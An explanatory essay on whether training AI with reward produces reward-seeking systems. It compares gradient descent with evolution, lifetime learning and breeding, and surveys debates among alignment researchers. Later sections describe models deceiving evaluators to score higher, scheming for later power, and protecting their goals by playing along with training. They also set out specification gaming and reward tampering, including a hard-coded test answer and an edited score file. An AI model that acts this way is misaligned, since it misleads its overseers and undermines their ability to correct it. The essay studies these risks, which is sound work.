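A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers start with random parameters and feed the network an enormous amount of text. At each point in a document, the network assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and a procedure called gradient descent adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The resulting model can continue almost any text, and developers usually train it to imitate examples of a helpful assistant. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as fixing a program or answering a customer. Each attempt gets a score, and gradient descent makes the high-scoring kind of attempt more likely. The scores may come from automatic tests, or from another model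 that predicts which answers human judges would prefer.

In one common method, the model writes several answers to the same problem and the algorithm compares each answer's score with the average. Suppose two of eight programs pass their tests and score 1, while the other six score 0. The average is 0.25, so the passing programs count as +0.75 and become more likely, and the failing ones count as −0.25 and become less likely. Once all eight pass, every difference is zero and the model stops learning from that problem. Similarly, the monkey's juice stopped producing a prediction error once the monkey expected it.

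The table compares this with the two human processes. The genome size comes from *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The brain figure comes from *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), in which Quintin Pope cautiously assumes that a brain changes twice a second.

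| | Evolution | Within-lifetime learning | Training a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Genes, about 750 megabytes in each genome | Connections in one brain | Every parameter in one network |
| How often | Once a generation | About 1.2 billion times in 20 years | After each batch of text or scored attempts |
| By what signal | Differences in reproduction | Errors in predicting sensations and rewards | Errors in predicting text, then scores on tasks |
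| What the learner already knows | Nothing | At birth, little beyond reflexes and built-in rewards | Before text prediction, nothing; before reinforcement learning, much of what people have written |

### The case for evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution mainly because nobody designs the result. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another part of the supplement, they say developers play the role of natural selection, not of an engineer. Developers keep adjusting an AI until it behaves as they want, without knowing what inside it produces the behaviour.

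*If Anyone Builds It* illustrates the danger with an AI trained to paint a barn red. The AI might come to like bright colours, smooth movements of its arm or approving looks from its owner, and any of these would get the barn painted. The owner would find out which only when circumstances changed, for example if the AI could get approving looks some other way.

This argument doesn't depend on evolution. It applies equally to the shepherd's dog, which learned to herd within its own lifetime and may do it either for the biscuits or for the sheep. Evolution is a very large example of the same thing, in which the learners became intelligent enough to invent contraception.

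Yudkowsky and Soares also accept that gradient descent differs from selection, but the difference makes them more pessimistic. Everything selection produces has to be encoded in 3 billion DNA bases (750 megabytes at two bits each), much of it repetitive. Our ancestors did better if they looked like good friends. The genome had no room for complete instructions on when to fake friendship, so the simpler solution was for people to really care about their friends. Gradient descent can store a vast number of separate patterns of conversation, so it could produce friendly talk without any friendship behind it.

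That is a reasonable but untested guess about why people are often sincere. It is also a reason not to take comfort in rejecting the comparison with evolution, because an AI could resemble us less than the comparison suggests and still turn out worse.

### The case for lifetime learning

Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, matches the processes differently. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly what human minds can.) In his example, an AI learns to play Pac-Man. The engineers' code corresponds to the genome, the training to a person's lifetime of learning, and the trained player to the way an adult thinks and acts. The engineers take the place of evolution, but they design the code deliberately.

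Byrnes bases this on the kinds of program that are worth finding by automatic search. A program that labels photographs takes little compute to run, so a computer can try it millions of times. It is also too complicated to write by hand, because it has to recognise lorries from every angle. A single run of a learning algorithm can take a supercomputer weeks, but the principles are simple enough for people to work out. Engineers therefore tend to write the learning algorithm themselves and use it to find the rest. This describes language models well, since people devised gradient descent and the network's layout, and training filled in the parameters.

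Pope argues against the "sharp left turn", the idea that an AI's abilities will suddenly outrun whatever keeps its aims in line. He points out that in evolution, each brain learns for a lifetime, nearly everything it learned is lost when its owner dies, and then the genes change slightly. Pope thinks it would be insane to train AI this way. Developers instead adjust the network they will use.

Pope also argues that a boy who grows up near an ice cream van learns to like ice cream from his own rewards. In Pope's terms, this boy and one who grew up on the savannah are two training runs of the same system on different data, so their differences don't tell us how one trained system will behave when its surroundings change. Pope therefore rejects the common account in which evolution trained people on the savannah and they then misbehaved in the modern world.

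He is right about the boys, but a single lifetime can also include a sharp change of surroundings. The soldiers who became addicted to heroin in Vietnam had done nearly all their learning in America, so they are a human example of a trained learner in a new situation. Comparing AI training to lifetime learning replaces the example of contraception with cases like this one, which aren't obviously more reassuring.

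Byrnes's comparison also fits the AI he expects in future better than it fits current language models. People never stop learning, and a person working through a hard question uses what she learned a few seconds earlier. Byrnes notes that GPT-3, an early language model, did not learn this way, because its parameters stayed the same while it answered. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* he distinguishes the systems he worries about most, which would be pure reinforcement learners, from "the LLMs of today".

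This matters for wireheading because a dose of cocaine changes the person who takes it. A model with fixed parameters could set its own score to the maximum and be no more inclined to do it again the next day. It would become more inclined only if the developers trained it further on that episode.

### Research fields, conversations and dogs

Another proposal from these online debates keeps both comparisons. It compares evolution to machine learning research as a whole, where researchers keep the designs that work and drop the others, and a person's lifetime to one training run. What people want differs both from what would spread their genes and from what would bring them the most reward. By analogy, an AI could end up wanting neither what its makers intended nor what would score highest in training.

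A critic of the proposal replied that developers can keep an AI much closer to their intentions than evolution kept humans to reproduction, because developers can judge it far more often. A defender compared the roughly five months of a large training run with the roughly fifty years it takes a person to have grandchildren, a ratio of 120. The critic thought the ratio should be at least 10,000, since selection usually needs thousands of years to produce a noticeable trait. Neither ratio is strong evidence of how well developers can control an AI, because frequent checks help only if they detect what has gone wrong, and an AI that does good work only to win approval would pass a check every day.

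Still, this seems the best comparison, because evolution and the selection of AI designs are both slow processes that produce learners. It also separates two kinds of human evidence. How far humans maximise reproduction bears on what a research field gets from selecting designs, while how far they maximise reward bears on what goals a particular model will develop.

Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, makes the opposite match. He compares gradient descent to human evolution, and human learning to what a model picks up from its input text, such as the rules of an unfamiliar game from a few examples in a conversation. This has some appeal, since people and models can both learn from a few examples. But a model normally gets no reward signal during a conversation that changes its parameters, so nothing in AI would correspond to dopamine, and we could learn almost nothing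 about AI from the electrode experiments.

In 2026, *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* cited dogs as a precedent for AI training. Breeders choose where their dogs live and which ones reproduce, much as developers choose a model's texts, tasks and scores. This kind of selection turned wolves into dogs, which have lower levels of a stress hormone than wolves and release more oxytocin when they see a human face. Most breeds rarely attack people unprovoked, and most of the exceptions were bred for aggression.

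The essay grants that human learning is in other ways more like AI training than breeding is. Gradient descent and the brain both make small, directed changes, while a breeder has to wait for useful traits to appear by chance. But people don't choose what their brains find rewarding, and cheating or humiliating someone can feel good, whereas developers can choose not to reward such behaviour.

Control over the reward is a large difference, but that control is less complete than it sounds, because developers can reward only what their scoring detects. The essay gives the example of a chatbot that goes along with a distressed user's delusions because users like flattery. It also imagines superhumanly intelligent dogs, which might replace us with ideal owners who never tire of throwing sticks. Thousands of years of breeding for good behaviour around people would not have shown whether the dogs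 cared about us or about being played with.

In *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, the pseudonymous writer peralice (2026) objects that natural selection could change brains only through genes, and no genome could guarantee that a person, whatever her surroundings, would grow up to want something as abstract as the spread of her genes. Training adjusts the model's "brain" directly, so evolution's failure to produce people who want this is poor evidence that training will fail. It would be better evidence about developers who wrote the learning algorithm and never looked at what it learned, which nobody is trying to do.

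peralice accepts the weaker conclusion that a process can select for one thing and produce an agent that wants another. She or he also thinks that analogies of this kind have had their day. Knowing that most wars kill fewer than a million people is useful for guessing about the next war, but it is no way to estimate the casualties of a war that is already under way. Researchers can now run experiments on the AI systems themselves, and even poor experiments of this sort are better evidence than a comparison with hominids. One reader agreed, and ranked human lifetime learning above evolution but below experiments on language models.

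That ranking seems right for existing systems. For future systems, people are still the only example of very capable general learners whose brains use reward, so it is worth asking how closely they fit the description.

### Whether people are reward learners

In reply to Turner's essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote that people don't appear to be purely reinforcement learners with a built-in reward function. Other processes in the brain have a massive effect on which goals a person ends up with. If those processes are what make people care about their friends, an AI without them might care about reward, and people's indifference to their own reward signal would be weak evidence either way.

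Christiano thought the details of two human desires, to avoid death and to see one's children succeed, fit badly with the theory that every human desire comes from reinforcement. Nobody can learn to fear death by dying, and parents' hopes for their children extend beyond the parents' own deaths. He added that the theory would be surprising even before looking at the evidence, because evolution selected minds for fitness and there is no obvious reason why the fittest mind should consist of reinforcement learning alone. He expected most psychologists to agree with him.

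Byrnes answered that a reward learner can have many other parts. The code for such an agent might include a model of the world that learns by predicting what comes next, a component that estimates future reward, another that computes the reward, and various instructions for moving information around. That is "a lot of stuff", but a programmer would still call the whole thing a reinforcement learning agent. Byrnes thinks the brain is similar. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes his picture of the brain as two systems, one that learns from experience and a mostly hardwired one that supplies the goals and reward signals. The hardwired system also does things that would be too dangerous to learn by trial and error, such as regulating the heartbeat.

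Byrnes called this a conjecture and said the psychologist Steven Pinker would strongly object to it. He also said he would have limited Turner's claim to a particular class of learners that model the world, and would have said only that such a learner won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward.

His reply addresses the word "purely" but doesn't answer Christiano's main point. Suppose a hardwired fear of losing control helps keep people away from heroin. The brain could still be a reward learner in Byrnes's sense, and an AI that learned the same way but lacked that fear might take the equivalent of heroin. To use people as evidence about AI, we would need to know which parts of the brain produce this restraint, and nobody knows that yet.

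Christiano's examples are weaker than his general point. A woman might learn about death from other people and fear it because she already wants to see her daughter grow up. That requires prediction and planning as well as reward, but Byrnes's kind of learner can do both.

In a separate exchange with Turner, Christiano tried to say how weak the evidence was. He compared two hypotheses, that reward learners usually come to care about reward and that they mostly come to care about other things. The fact that people care about the outside world should shift our opinion by the ratio

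P(people care about the world | reward learners mostly care about other things) ÷ P(people care about the world | reward learners usually care about reward)

The ratio's numerator can't be more than 1. Christiano thought the denominator was fairly high too, because evolution could have added whatever else was needed to make people care about the world. If the denominator is 0.8, the ratio is at most 1.25, and someone who started at even odds would move only to about 56 per cent. Turner's own estimate of the denominator was about 0.2, which allows a ratio of up to 5 and would move the same person to about 83 per cent.

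Turner thought there was little selection pressure for people to care about the world directly, since an ancestor who wanted only the warm feeling of having a healthy son would still have fed and protected him. Christiano asked whether such a person would give up her life for the boy. Turner conceded that she probably wouldn't and counted this as some evidence for Christiano's side. Sober and Wilson's argument about reliable parents also supports that side. Christiano added that people seem to care about reward more than he would have guessed from the amount of reinforcement learning that fits into a lifetime, so he doesn't think the human case shows much indifference to reward.

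The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller attacked Turner and Pope's theory of human values using evidence that values are heritable. Researchers usually estimate this from twins. Identical twins share essentially all their genes and fraternal twins about half of those that vary, so a common rough formula is

heritability = 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

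Twin studies have found substantial heritability for political attitudes, religiousness and many other traits. If identical twins' scores on a scale of political attitudes correlated at 0.6 and fraternal twins' at 0.4, for example, the heritability would be 0.4, meaning that genetic differences would account for about 40 per cent of the variation between people. Miller argued that such heritability fits badly with a theory in which values grow out of a few simple rewards and a lot of experience.

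Heritability doesn't show how genes have their effect, though. Twins who both find novelty unusually rewarding might both come to love travel, without any gene for travel. Someone in the discussion of Miller's critique pointed out that babies are born with a blink reflex but not with an abstract fear of death or a desire for dollar bills. Any genes that contribute to such fears and desires must work through years of experience.

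Turner and Pope doubt that a genome could wire up a circuit that responds only to the thought of death, because where a growing brain will store that thought can't be predicted. Miller replied that nobody can trace how genes build a hand either, and that selection only has to keep whatever works. Jumping spiders, for example, have extra eyes that detect predators behind them. But an eye develops in much the same place in every spider, while an idea learned at six may not be stored in the same place in every brain, so the comparison doesn't fully answer Turner and Pope. If Miller is even partly right, genes produced some human wants without much help from reward, which makes human wants a poorer guide to what reward alone would produce in a machine.

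### Knowing about reward before training begins

People and language models differ most in what they know when the rewards start. In 2022 Turner argued that for reward to become a system's main goal, the system would probably have to start seeking it early in training, before other goals had taken hold. But at that stage, he reasoned, the system would not know that reward existed, so it would have no thought of reward for training to strengthen. He has since withdrawn this argument.

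The argument works well for people, who come to value friends and hobbies long before they hear that the brain has a reward system. It fails for language models because, before reinforcement learning begins, they are trained on text about it, including textbooks that define its purpose as maximising a number. Turner's usual example in 2022 was a robot whose trainer pressed a button to reward it. He wrote in 2025 on his website, TurnTrout, that he hadn't understood at the time how much language models learn before reinforcement learning.

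A model working on its first scored programming task could already be thinking that the tests decide its reward, unlike the woman who thinks only of pizza and her friends. If the program passes, training may reinforce that thought along with the thoughts about the code. The model needn't see its score, because gradient descent changes its parameters after the attempt.

Turner says that training text could also encourage reward-seeking, because people have written a great deal about clever AI systems that will do anything for reward. A model that has learned both this stereotype and that it is a clever AI system might behave accordingly. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, although he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously.

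Knowing about reward is not the same as wanting it. Byrnes, for example, knows that cocaine is rewarding but is indifferent to it. Text prediction also teaches a model about honesty, kindness and doing a job properly. When the model's program passes its tests, training could reinforce the thought of helping the customer who asked for it. We can't infer from the human case how often this would happen, because children, unlike the model, start learning from reward before they have read about it.

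## When training on reward would produce an AI that seeks reward

A language model may already know about reward when reinforcement learning begins, but that doesn't mean it will pursue reward. Some AI researchers expect that enough training would turn a capable model into a reward-seeker, an AI that chooses actions because it expects training to reward them. Their argument resembles the mistaken argument that evolution must have made people want as many descendants as possible, but the two differ enough that we can't dismiss the argument about AI because of the resemblance.

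### The selection argument

Ajeya Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), imagines a company training a model called Alex on a wide range of tasks, with people scoring much of its work. Alex comes to understand that it is a model in training, and it learns what its evaluators believe. Where they are wrong, it scores higher by agreeing with them than by telling the truth. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have scored higher by not saying that the Earth goes round the Sun. A modern Alex might make a supply chain more efficient day to day but less resilient to rare shortages, because people notice only the efficiency.

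Cotra calls this "playing the training game". An honest model does as well as a game-playing one on most tasks but worse on tasks like these. Gradient descent strengthens whatever produced the higher scores, so she expects it to favour game-playing. In her view, an honest model could score as well as a game-playing one only if developers removed every situation in which Alex could tell that dishonesty would raise its score.

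Better scoring would be of limited help. In *Appendices* to the essay, Cotra considers having schoolchildren talk to Alex while older, better-informed pupils score its honesty, then moving both groups up through the school. This is meant to teach Alex always to be honest, because someone wiser might be judging. But Alex would realise that the developers must eventually run out of wiser judges. It could act as if the best-informed people available were always scoring it, and mislead them where they were wrong.

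Daniel Kokotajlo (2025) generalises the argument in *AI Goals Forecast*, which accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that he wrote with several colleagues. He argues that a model with any goal other than reinforcement, such as obeying its developers' written rules, will score lower in some training situations than if it cared only about reinforcement, and that training will then make it care more about reinforcement. He writes that for a clever model that understands its situation, "the best way to get reinforced is to try to get reinforced".

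### How often reward and the task diverge

Turner's main reply, which he illustrated with the red object, is that training can't favour a desire for reward over a desire for something that always accompanies reward, such as rubbish being in the bin.

Whether this reply works depends on the word "always". Paul Christiano describes a chain of events in which a model does a task, people believe that it did the task, the model gets a high reward, and gradient descent strengthens what it did. If a robot pushes the rubbish under the bed, the first event doesn't happen but the others still can. Human judgement of success is imperfect, so he expects training to include plenty of cases like this. In each of them, a model that aims at a later event in the chain will outscore one that aims at an earlier event.

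Kokotajlo also takes seriously the possibility that training on reward would not produce an AI that seeks it. Scoring might become accurate enough that obeying the rules and getting reward never conflict in training. Some other behaviour might also always coincide with reward and be easier to learn, such as moving up and to the right in some video games. He describes an experiment in which researchers trained a small network to find cheese in a maze, with the cheese always in the top right-hand area. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the network went past it towards the top right-hand corner.

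The maze experiment supports Turner, but only where two goals earn the same reward, since heading for the corner lost the network no reward in training. Cotra says she would change her mind if researchers repeatedly predicted cases in which gradient descent misses the goal that scores higher. For example, they might correctly predict that a model rewarded for approaching red objects would approach purple ones instead, even though it could recognise red. The maze experiment does not meet that standard. She thinks it would be risky to rely on gradient descent being powerful enough to produce a brilliant scientist but weak in just the way that keeps the scientist honest.

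Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, doubted that models would learn to want reward soon enough for it to matter. During a task, a model sees text and images but not its reward, so reward is a more abstract goal than the things it observes. He compared this with people, who find it easier to care about children than about genes. He thought models might eventually want reward, but perhaps only after they had become more capable than people.

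Christiano replied that people also want to leave a legacy, which they will never observe, and that a model can understand reward during training, whereas our ancestors knew nothing about genes. His side of the argument seems stronger for language models, which learn about reward from text before their first scored task. But understanding reward only makes it possible for a model to adopt it as a goal. How strongly training would favour that goal depends on how often pursuing it earns more reward.

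Ngo also pointed out that reward has no clear meaning once training is over. He suggested that a reward-seeking model might then try to get its conversations into the training data. Christiano answered that a model that gave up some of its score to do this would do worse on the attempts used in training, so gradient descent would remove the behaviour. He expected training to favour a model that ignores whether an attempt will be used in training and acts as if it will.

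### A race between two motives

A simple calculation shows how much the frequency of these conflicts matters. Suppose that on each task a model acts on one of two motives, either to get reward or to do the task as intended. The odds of the first motive against the second change after each update according to the rule

new log-odds = old log-odds + η × (*R*<sub>reward</sub> − *R*<sub>task</sub>)

Here η is the learning rate and each *R* is the average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, that the model gets when it acts on that motive. Suppose η is 0.1 and the reward motive starts at odds of 1 to 10,000, or log-odds of −9.21. Suppose also that on one task in twenty, the model earns 1 through some trick if it acts on the reward motive and 0 if it acts on the other, and that the two motives do equally well on the rest. The gap in average reward is then 0.05, so each update adds 0.005 to the log-odds,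 and the odds are even after 9.21 ÷ 0.005, or about 1,840, updates.

| Tasks on which the trick pays | Gap in average reward | Updates until level, from 1 to 10,000 | Updates until level, from 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 5% | 1,840 | 920 |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 9,200 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 92,000 | 46,000 |

If the reward motive started at odds of 1 to 10,000 and the trick worked on one task in twenty, 10,000 updates would give that motive an overwhelming lead. If the trick worked on one task in a thousand, the same number of updates would raise the odds to only about 1 to 3,700. Kokotajlo's point that training is finite is therefore a good reply only when conflicts are rare.

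If the gap were zero, as in Turner's example, the odds would never change. The gap could also be negative. Suppose that thinking about how the evaluators will score each answer takes up time and lowers the model's reward by 0.2 per cent on average, while a rare trick raises it by 0.1 per cent. Training would then make the reward motive rarer.

The rule probably makes it too easy for a rare motive to spread, because it changes the log-odds by the same amount no matter how rarely the model acts on that motive. If a model seeks reward only once in 10,000 attempts, training has few chances to reinforce the motive. In the simplest form of gradient ascent on the log-odds, each change is multiplied by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of attempts on which the model seeks reward. With a 5 per cent gap, the motives would then take about 2 million updates to become equally common starting from odds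 of 1 to 10,000, but only about 22,000 starting from odds of 1 to 100.

Under this second rule, the model's starting inclinations can matter more than the size of the gap. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a similar "rich-get-richer" effect, in which what a model learns can depend heavily on the strategies it explores first. Two developers could use the same tasks and scores and get models with different aims, because earlier training text made one model quicker to reason about how people would score its work.

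### Why a variety of tasks could favour reward-seeking

The gap in average reward also changes as a model improves. A model that can't yet write a program properly may gain a lot by exploiting a weak test, but a model that writes excellent programs has less to gain. *Physics of RL* (2026) builds this into a more detailed mathematical model. On each kind of task, the expected reward is

*R* = *pS* + (1 − *p*)*L*

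where *p* is the probability that the model reasons about reward, *S* is how well it does when it reasons that way, and *L*, the "local skill", is how well it does otherwise. Training can raise all three. It improves *S* and *L* faster the more often the model uses them, and both have the same ceiling, so a model can in principle reach a perfect score without ever thinking about reward.

On a single kind of task, reward-seeking can prevail over the local skill in two ways. It can start out more successful and spread before the local skill catches up, or it can start out equally successful and improve faster. If the local skill catches up first, training no longer favours thoughts about reward, and more training won't change that.

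With this added to the race, the result can be close. Suppose the gap starts at 5 per cent but halves every 1,000 updates as the model gets better at the task. Under the first rule, the log-odds then rise by only about 7.2 in total, however long training lasts. The reward motive ends at odds of about 1 to 7, so it governs 12 per cent of attempts.

Now suppose the training includes two kinds of task. Seeking reward on one kind makes the model more likely to seek it on both, by the same amount, but getting better at one kind doesn't help with the other. The gap on each kind closes as fast as before, but training on both kinds strengthens the reward motive. Its log-odds therefore rise by 14.4 instead of 7.2, and it ends up ahead by about 184 to 1.

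*Physics of RL* predicts that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. It defines "critical diversity" as the smallest number of kinds of task at which reward-seeking prevails. This number rises as the model's initial tendency to think about reward falls. The relationship is roughly linear on log-log axes, so each tenfold fall in that tendency multiplies the number of kinds of task needed by about the same factor.

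In *Appendices*, Cotra reaches a similar conclusion without the mathematics. A model that faces the same few situations can get by on habits that worked before, but one that keeps meeting new kinds of situations may do better by working out how to get the most reward in each. Turner also allowed for this possibility in 2022, writing that many different tasks might all reinforce thoughts about reward, while each reinforced its own skills only narrowly.

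The prediction depends on reward-seeking carrying over between tasks better than the alternatives do. A reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic also carries over well and has nothing to do with seeking reward. The same could be true of wanting to do what the user asked, which applies to writing a program, booking a train or translating a letter. Varied training should favour general motives over narrow habits, but it would favour reward-seeking over helpfulness only if reward-seeking also scored higher on some of the tasks.

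The post calls several of its own assumptions strong and unrealistic. One is that ordinary improvement at a task doesn't also help a model that is thinking about reward, and dropping this assumption would make reward-seeking more likely. The post proposes training small models in which researchers can set quantities such as *p*, *S* and *L*, to test whether the equations predict what happens. Until someone does this, the equations are better for identifying which quantities matter than for estimating how likely reward-seeking is.

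### Other motives that would earn the same scores

Even if training favours something more general than a habit, it need not favour a desire for reward. In December 2025 Alex Mallen, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed a "behavioral selection model" of training. In this model, an AI's motives affect its actions, its actions affect its scores, and its scores influence which motives guide it after deployment. A motive counts as fit if the actions it causes help it keep its influence over the AI's behaviour.

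In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), Mallen uses this model to argue that anyone who finds reward-seekers plausible should also expect several related types of AI. He calls the whole group fitness-seekers. They want influence after training, or something that closely leads to it, such as reward. The biological equivalent would be a person who tried to spread her genes. Our ancestors had no concept of spreading genes, but a language model can have the concepts of reward and of being chosen for use.

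Two other kinds of motive could earn the same scores. A schemer has a long-term goal and does well in training in order to gain power later. A model could also have a mixture of narrower drives that happen to produce high-scoring behaviour, much as hunger, affection and curiosity kept our ancestors alive and reproducing. Since all of these can fit the training record about equally well, Mallen thinks other factors determine which one emerges, such as how simple each is for a network to learn.

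He thinks simplicity favours fitness-seekers, because a single goal covers every task. Schemers share this advantage, but they also have to work out that doing well in training serves their real aim. If that extra step never changes what a model does in training, it might disappear. This is a reasonable guess, though we know little about which motives are simple for a network. Evolution and learning gave people a mixture of drives that looks complicated when written out.

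Developers could try to distinguish these motives with what Mallen calls an honest test. They would give a model control over its own training inside an isolated system, tell it truthfully that it has this control, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. Suppose the model believes them and expects them to replace it if it maximises its reward.

| What the model wants | What it would probably do |
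|---|---|
| High reward on the present attempt | Take the reward |
| To be the model that people use (an "influence-seeker") | Refuse, to keep its place |
| Power later, for some long-term aim | Refuse, to keep its chance of power |
| Several narrower things | Depends on which of them the offer appeals to |

This is close to Turner's test for a reward optimiser, since it offers the model reward without requiring it to do the task. Its weakness is that the model may not believe the offer. A reward-seeker that suspected a trick would behave well, because it would expect developers to penalise it for taking the reward.

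Failing the test is also more informative than passing it. Mallen worries that developers who find a reward-seeker will keep training until the model passes, and that this could leave them with an influence-seeker, which is harder to detect. He considers obvious reward-seeking less dangerous in one way, because developers would probably notice it before the model could do serious harm.

A reward-seeker can also care only about the reward for its present attempt. Mallen argues that such an AI would have little reason to cover up for another copy of itself. If developers asked it to check that copy's work, it would probably report any misbehaviour, since it would expect a higher score for doing so. A reward-seeker also need not behave badly in ordinary use. *Physics of RL* notes that it might ask itself what a good judge would reward and then do that.

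### Models that learn to plan for reward

gwern's objection to Turner was that a training method that does no planning can still train a network that plans, so it doesn't help to limit the argument to such methods.

His example is a choice between two levers, only one of which usually gives a reward. A simple network that takes no input learns to choose that lever, which is on the left. If the experimenter then stops training and swaps the levers, the network keeps choosing left forever. It has only learned an action that used to bring reward, so it isn't pursuing reward itself.

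gwern then imagines giving a different network a memory of its recent rewards, and training it by the same method while the levers sometimes swap. When they swap again, this network chooses the wrong lever perhaps five times and then changes, even though nobody has adjusted its parameters. In effect, it has learned to work out which lever pays.

A few failures could be enough reason for the network to change levers. Suppose that the good lever gives a reward 80 per cent of the time and the bad one 20 per cent, and that the odds are 1 to 99 that the levers have just swapped. Each failure of the lever that was good is four times as likely if they have swapped as if they haven't. After three failures the odds are 64 to 99. After four they are 256 to 99, so a swap is more likely than not and the network should change levers.

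This is a good objection to the idea that the training method alone determines whether a model pursues reward, but it doesn't show that such a model would pass Turner's test. A lever's only purpose is to give reward, so the network never has to choose between reward and a task. A network that had learned to plan could equally plan for a tidy room or a working program if those had come with reward throughout its training. gwern himself says that a method that plans may also train a network that doesn't, because habits take less computation.

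Another participant in the same discussion thought that people do plan for reward but are bad at it. On this view, someone refuses Nozick's experience machine because the thought of her family's grief is vivid enough to outweigh decades of pleasure that she can only vaguely imagine. Better planners should then pursue reward more consistently, and an AI might do so more than any person. A critic replied that some very rational people do the opposite. The theory could be tested by checking whether people who reason better accept the machine more often, but neither of them cited evidence about this.

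### Models that foresee their own retraining

A model that understands training can predict how training will change it. This could lead the model to seek or avoid reward, even if it doesn't value reward.

Suppose a robot wants rooms to be tidy, and realises that it would score higher by pushing the rubbish under the bed. If its developers train a hundred robots separately and keep only the one with the best score, a robot that refuses to hide rubbish will lose to one that does. The robot that wants tidy rooms therefore has a reason to hide the rubbish during training, so that it can tidy rooms later. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines the more worrying case of a model that does well in training in order to gain power. He put the chance of this at about 25 per cent if developers used ordinary methods to train a model that pursued goals, understood its situation and was somewhat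 more capable than people.

Gradient descent, however, changes parts of a single network rather than only keeping or discarding whole robots. When the robot gets reward for hiding rubbish, training strengthens whatever led it to do that, which may include thoughts about its score. The robot might gradually stop caring about tidy rooms, even though it hid the rubbish for the sake of tidy rooms. Carlsmith raises this as a problem for any model that tries to protect its goals by playing along with training. Training keeps changing the model and may well change its goals too, especially if they are mixed up with habits and impulses rather than stored separately from its skills.

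A robot that foresaw this would have a reason to leave the rubbish where people could see it and accept a lower score. Turner similarly argues that an intelligent agent would decline to press its own reward button, as some people refuse heroin to protect what they care about.

But a model in training would be less able than a person to resist. If the robot hides rubbish on only one attempt in 10,000, it still has a 63 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 10,000 attempts, and the reward then makes it more likely to do so again. Cotra similarly argues that if a model broke into the system that records its scores even once, this would strengthen whatever inclination led to it, unless people found out and penalised the model. She doubts that even a penalty would always be enough.

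Training can also change the robot when it refuses to cheat. If the algorithm compares several attempts at the same task and some of them cheat, the honest attempts score below average and become less likely. A person is rarely offered heroin more than a few times, and nobody adjusts her brain after each refusal by comparing it with what would have happened if she had accepted. A model is therefore more likely to keep its goals if it can avoid such temptations altogether, or if its developers keep them out of training.

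In practice developers do both kinds of selection, since they adjust each network by gradient descent and also choose which version to release. That choice might give a model that cared about its goals a reason to seek reward, while gradient descent might give it a reason to avoid reward.

### Three forecasts and the human comparison

Kokotajlo and his *AI 2027* colleagues Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland each estimated how likely various goals were to feature prominently in the behaviour of Agent-3, an imagined AI in the scenario that can do the work of a research engineer. More than one goal can be prominent, so the figures add up to more than 100 per cent.

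| Goal | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developers' written rules | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What the developers intended | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| A distorted version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward or reinforcement | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Things that went with reward in training, or are useful for most goals | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else | 50% | 90% | 50% |

Kokotajlo gave reward-seeking ten times the probability that Larsen did, though they had worked on the same scenario and presumably knew the same arguments. Kokotajlo says all three of them are extremely uncertain. Their figures are better evidence that the arguments don't settle the question than that any particular probability is right.

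The forecast uses people as a counterargument to the idea that trained AIs would seek reward. It notes that most people aren't obsessed with their own reinforcement, and that the closest examples are drug addicts and egoists who put their own happiness above everything else. That is fair if reward-seeking means wanting the reward signal itself, as a person with an electrode in their brain might.

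But the forecast also counts a model as reward-seeking if it only wants to score highly, or to do whatever training would have reinforced. The human equivalent of this is much more common, and people who would never take heroin may still spend years doing whatever their employers reward. Cotra compares Alex to a student who knows how a professor's politics affect the marking, and to a young lawyer who knows that drinking with colleagues after work will help her become a partner. The forecast lists employees who work for promotion and their manager's approval as a looser parallel, and raises the possibility that most corporations pursue profits in the same way.

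## What AI systems do when reward and the task come apart

A model whose goal is a high score and a model whose goal is to do the task well will usually write the same program. They behave differently only when the scoring is wrong, for example because one of the tests contains a mistake. Researchers have found many cases in which a model chose the score over the task, but a model can do that without having reward as its goal.

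### Gaming, tampering and seeking

Suppose a developer asks a model for a function that returns the smallest of three numbers, but one of the tests wrongly expects 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. A correct function will fail this test. The model could pass it by adding a rule that returns 20 for exactly these numbers. This is specification gaming, which means scoring well on a task by an unintended route. The model could also open the file that stores its score and change a 0 to a 1. This is reward tampering, which means changing the mechanism that computes or records the reward.

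The expectation of reward can motivate a model to take either of these actions or to do honest work. A model can also game a test without considering reward, if similar tricks earned reward in training and became habits.

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained a model to answer questions about charts but rewarded it only for the format of its answers. Its reward rose 4.7-fold while its accuracy rose 1.1-fold. A model can learn to follow a format without knowing that anyone is scoring it.

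A model that rewrites the tests is harder to classify. It has changed how its work is scored, but it may care only about making the tests pass. Redwood Research gives a clearer case of caring about reward, in which a model finds a bug that lets it overwrite the reward used in training. A pure reward-seeker would use the bug even if the tests still failed and people still saw a low score.

Gaming is common even in recent models. In June 2026 METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, reported that it had detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. METR also estimated the model's time horizon (how long a task it can complete), but did not consider the estimates robust.

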